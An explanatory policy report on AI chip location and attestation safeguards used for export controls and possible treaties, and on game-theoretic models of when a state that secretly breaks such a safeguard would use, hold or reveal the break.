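# Why a state that defeats an AI chip safeguard would keep it secret, and how often such breaks would be discovered

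## What a chip safeguard reports and what it means to break one in secret

An AI chip safeguard is a function in an AI chip, or in software that runs beside it, that reports or limits the chip's location or use so that someone can check or enforce a rule. AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and most of those in dispute come from the American company NVIDIA. The United States forbids the sale of the best ones to China, but smugglers take them there anyway. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, described a common route in which a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. American export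 officials have few people to track such shipments, so a chip that could prove its location would help them a lot.

Safeguards could also serve agreements between states, though no agreement yet relies on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes functions that would let an outsider check how the chips in a data centre connect to one another, and even cap how many can work together. A treaty limiting the training of very large models might need such functions. In both uses, one government (the verifying state) relies on reports about the chips or conduct of another (the bound state). Under export controls, the bound state is the one the chips must not reach, and it has not agreed to anything.

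A break is a working way to make a safeguard report compliance when there is none, or to switch off its limits. If the bound state's intelligence service finds one, it has to decide whether to keep the break secret and continue to appear compliant. The verifying state would like to know how often it would discover such a break. No state's break of a chip safeguard had become public by December 2026, which is what one would see whether there were no breaks or several secret ones. The evidence therefore has to come from related cases: formal models of secret capabilities, wartime codebreaking, government rules on software flaws, and defeated safeguards in other hardware.

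### Attestation

Attestation is a signed message by which a chip proves its identity and state to a remote party, using a secret key that the chip stores. NVIDIA described its own version in May 2026, on the general release of Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The procedure runs like this:

1. A small program on the server that houses the GPU (the "agent") asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, and of its configuration.
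2. The GPU signs the measurements with its own credentials, for which NVIDIA vouches through a chain of certificates.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence over a secure channel to a verification server that NVIDIA runs.
4. The server compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily, or whenever the customer asks. A pass means a genuine NVIDIA chip with this identity is running unaltered firmware. It doesn't show who is using the chip or what they are computing. A pass is reliable only if the key has never left the chip and the chip measures itself correctly. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign anything as if they were the chip.

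### Location checks

A location check also times the chip's reply. A landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. The server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server obeys *d* ≤ *ct*/2, where *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. The true distance is usually much less, because signals in glass fibre move at roughly two thirds of the speed of light and take detours. With several landmarks, the verifier draws a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

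If a chip is licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, its reply to a landmark server in the same city should arrive within a millisecond or two. If somebody moves the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 25 through fibre. The new owners can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but they cannot remove any. A relay in Kuala Lumpur does not help them, because it still has to fetch the signature from Shenzhen. Because timing is hard to cheat, a serious adversary would instead copy the chip's secret key to a device in Kuala Lumpur or take control of the landmark server.

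Ordinary network trouble also adds delay, so a chip whose owner is complying will sometimes fail a check, and a single failure is weak evidence of a violation.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* made an early case for timing over satellite positioning, arguing that GPS is easier to fake. GPS signals also fail to get through data-centre walls. The most recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favoured timed checks under central control, with a certified third party running the servers and physical inspections to follow up the leads. They thought such a system would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs,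 but they also warned of "significant shortcomings" that they think have had too little attention.

Location checks have limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best case at about 20 miles, and El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* puts it at about 20 kilometres. Both trace the figure to CSET. Either is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. A chip that is off, in storage or offline sends nothing. Because timing does not reveal who is using a chip, a Chinese firm that rents time on a GPU in Malaysia passes every check without breaking the safeguard.

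### What existed in December 2026

Fleet Intelligence, the safeguard that NVIDIA has deployed, began as a tool for data-centre owners to monitor temperatures, power use and faults. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, it was optional software that customers install themselves, and the company said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported around the same time that the software would estimate a chip's location from signal delays to NVIDIA's servers.

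On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The aim is to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control office, audits them. NVIDIA also says it will keep visiting customer sites after shipment, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no start date or list of chip models, and that nobody outside has checked the count. Coverage is also thinner than the count suggests, because attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can send monitoring data through Fleet Intelligence but no signed proof of integrity, although researchers have demonstrated a timed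 location check on H100s.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip; on-site audits, timed signals or a company's own declaration would qualify. (The bill's summaries call the declaration "company attestation", meaning a sworn statement, not cryptographic attestation.) A second rule, also due within a year, would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached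 a prohibited user, and whenever there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's people told him in private that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence authorisation act with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. If it does so in December 2026, the first deadline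 falls in December 2027.

Everything beyond this is a proposal. Nobody has built the network of neutral landmark servers that CSET recommends. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Caps on how many chips can work together exist only on paper. The Chip Security Act would provide for locating chips but not disabling them, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. According to Infobae, Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. So in late 2026, a bound state that wanted to defeat a safeguard would mostly be falsifying reports, because there are hardly any limits to switch off.

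### One chip or all of them, a stolen key or a flaw

An operator can evade a safeguard in many ways without breaking it, such as turning the monitoring agent off or leaving chips in a warehouse. The verifying state then receives no report, which is suspicious in itself and would be reportable under the committee's text. Breaking the safeguard lets the operator send a report that shows nothing wrong.

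Some breaks defeat the safeguard on only one chip. Each chip signs with its own key, so a laboratory that opens a chip and reads out its key can impersonate only that chip. To hide ten thousand chips this way, an intelligence service would have to repeat the operation ten thousand times. Some attempts would fail, and the number of technicians who know about the operation would grow. Laboratory attacks have already extracted attestation keys from server processors. Because of this danger, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. They report up to 100% correct re-identification, though only in small-scale tests.

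A break that works on every chip of a type is harder to get but takes much less effort to use. It can come from a design flaw, such as firmware that an attacker can make return the expected measurements while something else is running. It can also come from theft of one of the maker's signing keys that certify all the other keys, which would let the thief certify chips that do not exist. An intermediate case, between breaking a single chip and breaking every chip, is a flaw that all the chips share but that an attacker can exploit only one board at a time, with tools and physical access.

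How a break ends depends on whether it relies on a flaw or a stolen key. A flaw is present in every copy of the product, so anyone with the skill may find it. The maker can fix a firmware flaw with an update, but a flaw in the circuits requires a new chip, and chips already in the field stay breakable. Studying the chip won't reveal a stolen key, because the design is still sound. Once the maker learns that a single chip's key was stolen, it can easily have the verification server refuse that key. Refusing a stolen master key is harder because honest customers' chips depend on it too.

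### What a bound state can do with a break

The obvious way to use a secret break is continuously, by moving chips to forbidden sites or running forbidden work on them while their reports show nothing wrong. The state benefits for as long as this continues, but it also risks discovery the whole time, because the chips draw power and occupy buildings.

A state can save the break for a crisis instead of using it right away. It would obey the rule until the limit began to hold it back, then shift a large amount of computing all at once. This leaves very few traces, but the break may no longer work when the state needs it.

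Even a state that the safeguard restricts might have reason to tell the maker about a flaw. NVIDIA built its attestation from its "confidential computing" technology, which customers use to keep their data secret from whoever runs the servers. A state whose own banks or ministries rely on that technology may want the flaw closed before a third country finds it. To hide its role, the state might report the flaw through a researcher with no visible tie to the government.

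A state that publicly announces a break would quickly lose the use of it, but the announcement might also discredit the safeguard. That could be worthwhile for a government that wants tracked chips to look untrustworthy, as Beijing perhaps does when its regulators question NVIDIA about backdoors.

Last, the state can leave the regime. Under a treaty that means withdrawing, and under export controls the equivalent is telling companies to stop buying American chips or to remove the monitoring software. A state can leave without breaking the safeguard, which is the main reason a state that does break it would tend to do so secretly. A state that hides a break wants something it gets only while it looks compliant, either more chip shipments or the other side's restraint under an agreement. Steady use and holding both preserve that benefit, while announcing the break or leaving the regime gives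 it up.

### How a break comes to light

Rediscovery happens when a second party, such as an academic team, another intelligence service or the chip maker's own testers, independently finds the same flaw. The concept hardly applies to stolen keys. A report of a flaw in a GPU also doesn't show the verifying state that anyone ever used it.

Using a broken safeguard leaves traces. The same key may answer checks from two places, or a chip may turn up in a Chinese data centre while its reports still come from Malaysia. An inspector may count the racks and find fewer GPUs than are signing reports. But the design CSET favours uses inspections to investigate leads, which come largely from failed checks. A chip with a working break never fails a check, so only inspections that do not depend on leads would catch it. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, complains that the committee's text provides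 only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice ones. Her complaint applies more strongly to a working break than she suggests.

People who know about a break may talk about it or defect. Their number grows as the break is used, quickly if technicians must apply it chip by chip, and slowly if it relies on a stolen master key kept in one office. The verifying state may also learn of the break through its own espionage, from an intercepted message or a source in the laboratory, and would then have to keep that knowledge secret.

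A break can also end without the verifying state learning of it. NVIDIA regularly changes its firmware and releases new generations of chips, and a routine redesign can close a flaw without anyone learning that it had been exploited. Attestation speeds this up because NVIDIA's integrity checks confirm that firmware is current as well as unaltered, so a bound state that wants clean reports cannot stay on the old, breakable version unless its break also forges the version number. The state that held the break loses it, as it would through exposure, but avoids the scandal. The verifying state still has the false reports from earlier years on file as true ones. The discovery rate, the chance per year that a secret break becomes known to the verifying state, therefore excludes such closures, and it can be low even where breaks do not last long.

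## Models of when to use a secret capability and when to hold it

A state with a working break has to keep deciding whether to use it, knowing that use may reveal it. Intelligence services faced the same problem with double agents and broken ciphers, and political scientists have modelled it since the 1970s.

### Axelrod's model of surprise

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), treated cracked codes, spies, new weapons and sudden changes of routine as resources for surprising an opponent. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so an owner who uses it on a minor matter may not have it for a major one.

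He illustrated the choice with a die. Players roll, then either cash in the roll or pay to roll again for a better one. His results match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and cashing in pays $3 for every spot on the die. A player who always cashes in the first roll makes $7 on average. Holding out for a two or better raises the average to $7.80. Holding out for a three or better raises it to $8.25, because the player takes an average of one and a half rolls, which cost $5.25, and collects an average of $13.50. Higher thresholds lower the average, to $8 for a four or better, $6 for a five or better, and a $3 loss for a six.

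Axelrod proved that the best policy in his model is a threshold rule, which means waiting until the stakes reach some level and then acting. He also proved that a threshold rule need not be optimal in a broader class of models, where the present situation affects the odds of the next one. That matters for chips because crises tend to build.

### Stealth and persistence

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways into an opponent's computers. Time runs in years, and the owner of the capability needs to know the following:

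- The stakes *s* are what using the capability would gain this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is.
- The threshold *T* is the lowest stakes at which the owner uses the capability, and *G*(*T*) is its average gain in the years when it does.
- The discount rate *w* is what a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical.
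- Stealth *S* is the chance that the capability still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence *P* is the chance that it still works next year if the owner does not use it now.

Let *V* be the value of a working capability at the start of a year, before the owner learns the stakes. If the stakes reach *T*, the owner uses it, gains *G*(*T*) on average, and has a chance *S* of still holding something worth *V* a year later, which is worth *wSV* today. If the stakes fall short, the owner gains nothing now and keeps *wPV*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

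*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] · *wPV*

*V* appears on both sides. Moving every term that contains it to the left gives

*V* · [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)] = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*)

and dividing gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The owner picks the *T* that makes *V* largest. There is also a quicker way to see the decision. Once the owner knows this year's stakes, using the capability is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so it should use the capability now if

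*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the capability. *P* − *S* is how much using it raises the chance of losing it, and *wV* is what the owner would lose.

### The die with numbers

Axelrod and Iliev give an example in which the stakes each year equal the roll of a six-sided die, with *w* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.8. The table shows the value of the capability for each threshold when use nearly always ruins it (*S* = 0.1) and when use adds no risk (*S* = 0.8).

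| Use at stakes of | Chance per year | Average gain | Value, *S* = 0.1 | Value, *S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 3.85 | **12.50** |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 4.14 | 11.90 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | **4.29** | 10.71 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 4.20 | 8.93 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 3.74 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.60 | 3.57 |

For the threshold of 3 with *S* = 0.1, the numerator is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the denominator is (1 − 0.72) + 2/3 × 0.63 = 0.70, so the capability is worth 3/0.70 = 4.29. The short rule gives the same threshold, since 0.63 × 4.29 = 2.7, which makes the capability worth using on a roll of 3 but not on a roll of 2. With *S* = 0.8, using the capability does not reduce its expected future value. The owner therefore uses it every year, and it is worth 3.5/0.28 = 12.50, almost three times as much.

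Greater persistence, by contrast, favors waiting, because an owner gains little by saving a capability that won't last. Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence and found that an owner with a persistence of 0.4 or less should use the capability at once, however low the stakes. At a persistence of 0.8, it should wait until the stakes reach 3, and at 1.0, until they reach 4.

The best time to act also depends on how much the stakes vary. A thief of credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and should steal as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Between states, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by replacing payoffs of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With *S* = 0.1 and the other values as before, the owner should then wait for a payoff of at least 16, which comes up one year in three, instead of acting in two years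 out of three.

### Which chip breaks a state would use and which it would hold

For a chip break, the stakes are what the forbidden computing would be worth to the bound state that year. Persistence is the chance that the break isn't closed by a redesign, a firmware update or an outsider's discovery. Stealth is persistence minus the chance that using the break reveals it.

If nobody can tell the forged reports from true ones and nothing else reveals the break, *S* equals *P* and the state should use the break constantly from the start. A stolen master key guarded by a few people comes closest to this. Even then, the hidden chips leave physical traces, so *S* will be somewhat lower than *P*. In the die example, though, constant use remains the best policy as long as it adds less than about 12 percentage points a year to the chance of losing the break.

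A state should hold back a break if using it would reveal it. Suppose its only worthwhile use is to move tens of thousands of chips at once into a forbidden training run, which the verifying state would probably notice within months. In this case, shown in the *S* = 0.1 column, the state keeps sending true reports until the stakes are high enough to justify using the break.

The model is probably too favourable to holding because it treats use as all or nothing, whereas a state can forge reports for fifty chips or fifty thousand. Small-scale use gains less but is much harder to notice, so a state might use a break a little every year and keep large-scale use for a crisis.

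Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what one sees when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be holding a capability back until the stakes rise. Several years of clean reports therefore give the verifying state only weak evidence that a safeguard will hold in a crisis. Axelrod had earlier suggested that leaders tend to be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

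Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to four cases and thought three fitted, including Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant. The exception was China's halt of rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these metals, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. In the model's terms, the threat had high persistence and very low stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China should have saved it for something bigger.

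This is only modest support, because they assigned the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event, and a decision is not hard to make look rational with three adjustable quantities. They attributed the early use of China's everyday computer espionage against American firms to either low persistence or high stealth, but couldn't say which. The model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what a given government will do.

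### Adding the benefit of looking compliant

Axelrod and Iliev count the loss of the capability as the only downside of using it. A bound state that is caught forging reports also loses its appearance of compliance. The extension below is this report's own.

Let *b* be what appearing compliant brings the bound state in a year, in the same units as the stakes. It might be extra chip shipments or the other side's restraint. Three assumptions complete the picture:

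1. The state collects *b* in every year that it starts out looking compliant, whether or not it uses the break.
2. With probability 1 − *P*, someone closes the flaw during the year for reasons unconnected with its use. The state loses the break but still looks compliant, so it collects *b* every year from then on. That stream is worth *b* + *wb* + *w*²*b* + …, or *b*/(1 − *w*), which is 10*b* at *w* = 0.9.
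3. Use adds a probability *P* − *S* that the verifying state discovers the break. After that the state gets nothing.

The equation for *V* gains two terms, this year's *b* and the discounted chance of a quiet repair:

*V* = *b* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] · *wPV* + *w*(1 − *P*) · *b*/(1 − *w*)

Solving as before leaves the denominator unchanged:

*V* = [Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*) + *b* + *w*(1 − *P*) · *b*/(1 − *w*)] / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)]

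With *w* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.8, the terms in *b* add up to *b* + 1.8*b* = 2.8*b*. For *S* = 0.1, the values are:

| Use at stakes of | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.85 | 5.38 | 6.92 |
| 2 or more | 4.14 | 5.88 | 7.62 |
| 3 or more | **4.29** | 6.29 | 8.29 |
| 4 or more | 4.20 | 6.55 | 8.91 |
| 5 or more | 3.74 | **6.60** | 9.46 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 6.23 | 9.87 |
| Never | 0 | 5.00 | **10.00** |

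The best threshold for using the break rises from 3 to 5 when looking compliant is worth half a spot on the die each year. If it is worth a full spot, the state never uses the break. The rule *s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V* still holds, because the terms in *b* are the same whether the state uses the break or waits. At *b* = 0.5, using the break loses an expected 0.63 × 6.60 = 4.2 in future value, so only a roll of 5 or 6 justifies it. At *b* = 1 the expected loss is 0.63 × 10 = 6.3, which is above the die's maximum of 6. The third assumption is lenient because it treats some closures after use as coincidence. Treating every loss after use as a discovery changes the values slightly but leaves the thresholds at 3, 5 and never.

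The state never uses the break if the highest possible stakes are below *w*(*P* − *S*) · *b*/(1 − *w*). Here that happens once *b* passes 0.95, a surprisingly low threshold at about a quarter of the average stakes of 3.5. With the skewed payoffs that run up to 32, *b* has to reach about half of the average stakes, because using the break in a rare great crisis is worth more than years of good standing.

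The break is also worth less as *b* rises. A state without a break would collect 10*b* just by complying. If we subtract that from the best value in each column, the break adds 4.29 when *b* = 0, 1.60 when *b* = 0.5, and nothing when *b* = 1. A state that profits a good deal from looking compliant therefore has less reason to spend money on finding a detectable break.

If using the break leaves no trace, *S* equals *P* and use does not raise the chance of losing it. The state then uses the break every year, whatever *b* is, and still collects *b*. If use does raise that chance, a larger *b* lowers the added risk at which constant use is still best. At *b* = 1, constant use is best only if it adds less than about 6 percentage points a year to the chance of losing the break, half the limit at *b* = 0.

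The value of *b* should include only what the state would lose if its break were discovered. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a related choice from the victim's side, where the response depends on whether the victim can trace the attack to a perpetrator and has a workable punishment. *b* is small if the verifying state would suspect a smuggling ring rather than a government, or would keep selling chips because its own companies want the revenue. It is probably also small under export controls, since a country already shut out has little good standing to lose, though discovery could still threaten the shipments that reach it through third countries. Under a treaty that restrains both sides, *b* could be large. A state would therefore probably use the same break earlier and more steadily under export controls than under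 a treaty.

### If the state misjudges the stakes or the stealth

The model assumes that the state knows this year's stakes and can estimate stealth and persistence. Axelrod and Iliev list making these estimates as an open problem, and they think the gains and losses from use are the hardest to estimate.

Errors about the threshold matter little. In the *S* = 0.1 example, holding out for a 4 instead of a 3 loses 2 per cent of the value. Errors about stealth can do much more damage, and *b* makes them worse. Suppose *b* = 1 and the state believes its forgeries are undetectable (*S* = 0.8) when in fact *S* = 0.1. It uses the break every year and ends up with 6.92, less than the 10 it would have had with no break. If it instead believes *S* = 0.1 when *S* = 0.8, it never uses a break that would have added 12.5. A cautious service therefore has good reason to test its forgeries on its own copy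 of the verification system before using them, though this can't show whether the other side's spies would discover the break.

Axelrod points out that the stakes depend on how relevant the resource is to an event as well as on how important the event is. If a state would use a break to train a large model over several months, a three-week armed crisis may add little to the break's value. The stakes may be highest in the years when a rival is about to pull ahead in AI. Those years may look peaceful from outside, so the stakes are easy to misread.

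### If using or holding the break changes the stakes

Axelrod assumes the stakes are independent of the owner's choice, like the roll of a die. That assumption fails for a chip break in at least two ways.

First, a state that uses a break steadily builds up computing power or trained models. These change the value of later access, perhaps lowering it because the state already has what it needs, or raising it because the state has a programme to supply. Second, *b* may collapse just as the stakes rise. In a serious crisis the verifying state may stop chip shipments or abandon its restraint whatever the reports show. A state that expects this has nothing left to protect by looking compliant, so it would use the break at the start of the crisis, even if never using it is the best choice in the table for normal years.

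The threshold rule can also fail when crises build from year to year, as Axelrod's proof allows. In the die example with *S* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, a state that is sure this year's 4 will be followed by a 6 does slightly better by holding the break, which is worth 4.60, than by using it now, which is worth 4.57. A state that is sure a 3 will be followed by a 1 should use the break at once. A state with both expectations would therefore use the break on a 3 but hold it on a 4, which no threshold allows.

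Axelrod notes that if the risk of losing a resource accumulates by the year, an owner who expects a long peace may well lose it before anything important happens. He sees this as an incentive to exploit the resource in peacetime, for instance to influence the other side's defence investments. A firmware flaw carries this kind of risk, because routine updates can remove it whether or not there is a crisis.

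### If the state is not a single decision-maker

In practice, the intelligence service that holds the break is a different organisation from the ministry or company that wants the computing power. The service gains little from the extra chips and loses a source if the break comes to light. An AI company may gain a great deal from the chips and lose nothing when the other side ends its restraint.

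If the service decides, it will tend to wait for stakes that are too high. In the example with *S* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, waiting for a 6 loses about 40 per cent of the break's value, whereas using it every year loses only 10 per cent. With *b* = 1, constant use does the damage, lowering the total from 10 to 6.92. The state might also fail to decide at all, for instance if a company starts using a break locally without the foreign ministry knowing what that puts at risk.

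### If a rival holds the same break

Axelrod and Iliev model an owner who faces a target but no rival, and they suggest a two-sided version as further work. A rival might be another bound state that has found the same flaw, or a criminal group selling it to smugglers. If the rival uses the break clumsily, the maker fixes the flaw and no one can use it. If the rival has an even chance of causing this each year, stealth and persistence both halve, to 0.05 and 0.4, and the best threshold in the die example falls from 3 to 2. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the same pressure on attackers, who may use a new technique early for fear that someone else will expose it first.

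Using an exploit can also teach it to a rival. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a conflict in which each side is unsure whether the other knows of a flaw, and may capture an exploit that the other has used and attack with it in turn. The best move is sometimes to disclose the flaw, or to patch one's own machines and then attack. An earlier model by Schramm had indicated that waiting only lowers a player's chance of winning, but it assumed that each side knows whether and when the other found the flaw. Bao and colleagues think that unrealistic, since states keep such finds secret. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) simulates a case based on EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the government that held it. In the simulation, the government refrains from attacking when its opponent probably lacks a working exploit, because the attack could teach the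 opponent how to build one.

For chip safeguards, this danger is greatest under a treaty that checks both sides. If the verifying state recognises a report forged by the bound state and works out the method, it could say nothing and forge its own reports. The treaty would then no longer restrain the verifying state, and the bound state would not know.

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, analysed a game in which two states may find the same flaw, and each either stockpiles it or has the maker fix it. A state that holds a flaw the other lacks gains 1, the other state loses 1, and each state loses *δ* from an unfixed flaw through crime and general insecurity. If the two are equally skilled and *δ* is below one third, both stockpile. Above that, one state fixes what it finds and the other stockpiles. It is never stable for both to fix what they find, except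 in the limiting case *δ* = 1, because a state that expects the other to do so gains by keeping its own finds. The result applies only partly to chips. States in the game gain from being able to threaten the other side's computers, which a forged location report doesn't let them do, and *δ* is probably low for a flaw that only helps people hide chips.

Axelrod and Iliev expected persistence to fall as more people search for flaws, and AI has greatly increased the amount of searching. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents can now find the same flaw cheaply and independently. They cite Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. They criticise earlier models, including Axelrod and Iliev's, for treating each side's capability as fixed. In their own game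 between a defender and an attacker, the defender benefits from getting an AI model first, but not from both sides getting the same model.

If NVIDIA gets the strongest models before foreign intelligence services do, it should find more of the flaws in its firmware first. A service that already knows of a flaw would then expect it to stay usable for less time and, by the threshold rule, would use it sooner. Better searching for flaws would not shorten the useful life of a stolen signing key.

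## When a state would reveal a break, and when the state that finds one stays silent

In the models so far, a break is discovered against the wishes of the state that made it. But that state can also reveal its break on purpose, and a verifying state that discovers one can keep quiet about it. Both choices affect how many breaks the rest of the world hears about.

### Why showing a capability tends to ruin it

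*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) contrasts secret ways into an opponent's computers with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. But if a state threatens to use a hidden software flaw and gives enough detail to be believed, the target can fix the flaw. Without that detail, the target can't tell the threat from a bluff. The target also can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns, just as the United States couldn't have credibly promised Japan in 1941 to ignore a warning about Pearl Harbor.

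A state can lose a large investment when others discover its capability. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and that defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. They conclude that such capabilities suit "winning" much better than "warning".

A break in a location check loses its value even more easily than the attacks they have in mind. A forged report works only if the verifying state believes it. Once that state learns that someone can forge reports from a certain chip model, it can disregard all reports from that model the same day, even if a repair takes years.

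Gartzke and Lindsay allow an exception for implants in hardware that the target can't reach quickly, which an attacker might reveal and still use for a while. A flaw in a chip's circuits looks similar, because no update can fix it. The exception would help a state that had removed a limit, but not one that had only been forging locations. If a treaty capped how many chips could work together, and a state had found a way around the cap in the hardware, it would still have its large cluster after announcing this.

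### When revealing might still pay

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), think earlier scholars gave too little weight to the incentives to reveal secret capabilities. Rivals in a long peacetime competition want political gains from their military strength, and a capability can't impress an opponent that doesn't know about it. Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal a capability if it could be duplicated, and if the opponent may not be able to counter it.

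By these conditions, a state that steals a master signing key should keep quiet, because the maker can replace the key and the state may never get another. An intelligence service with several firmware flaws could reveal one and keep the rest, but the maker would probably fix the revealed flaw within weeks. Revealing makes the most sense for a flaw in the chip's circuits, when the service knows of others like it. Even then, the opponent could respond without repairing the flaw, by sending inspectors or no longer shipping the chip.

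It is also unclear whom a forged location report would impress. A rival might be impressed by what the state built with the hidden chips, such as a strong military model, but the model would deter the rival only if the rival knew about it. Showing it off could reveal the break, because the model might be too good for the chips the state admits to having. The state could attribute the model's quality to better algorithms, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove because they can only estimate how much computing a model took.

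A state might have other reasons to reveal a break:

- It may want to discredit a regime it dislikes. A flaw that any competent laboratory can reproduce would be hard for the chip maker to deny, and would carry weight with third countries deciding whether to accept monitored chips.
- It may want to bargain. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes "burning" a flaw, which means privately giving the target its details along with a list of demands. The target loses nothing yet, but it can be fairly sure that the flaws still in reserve are at least as damaging.
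- It may want to stop a rival from using the same flaw.
- It may want to push its own companies towards domestic chips.

Bargaining looks the weakest of these, because the bound state would be hoping for looser rules, but showing that tracking fails could lead the verifying state to ban exports to Malaysia altogether. The verifying state also has no way to check whether the flaw it was shown is the only one.

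Stopping a rival from using a break is a better reason to reveal it, but that calls for a private report to the chip's maker. Publishing the flaw would reveal it to everyone, and if it lies in the circuits, it would remain exploitable for as long as the chips run. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), Allison and Herzog raised a related worry about Green and Long's argument.

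Revealing a break helps a state promote its domestic chips only if the break makes foreign chips less attractive. A Chinese company has no reason to avoid a GPU because someone can fake its location. If anything, that makes the chip more attractive, since such a buyer objects to the chip reporting its location at all. A flaw that exposes customers' data would give the company a reason to avoid the chip, and a break in attestation might expose it, since attestation rests on confidential computing.

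The last reason to reveal a break, and the strongest, is to discredit the regime. Whether that reason is enough depends on what the bound state expects to replace the safeguard. If the verifying state would give up on control, the bound state gains by exposing the safeguard as useless. If the verifying state would instead halt shipments or demand inspections, the bound state does better with a broken safeguard that its opponent trusts. An intelligence service that expected the second outcome would even want Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, and would hold back its break until the checks were in place.

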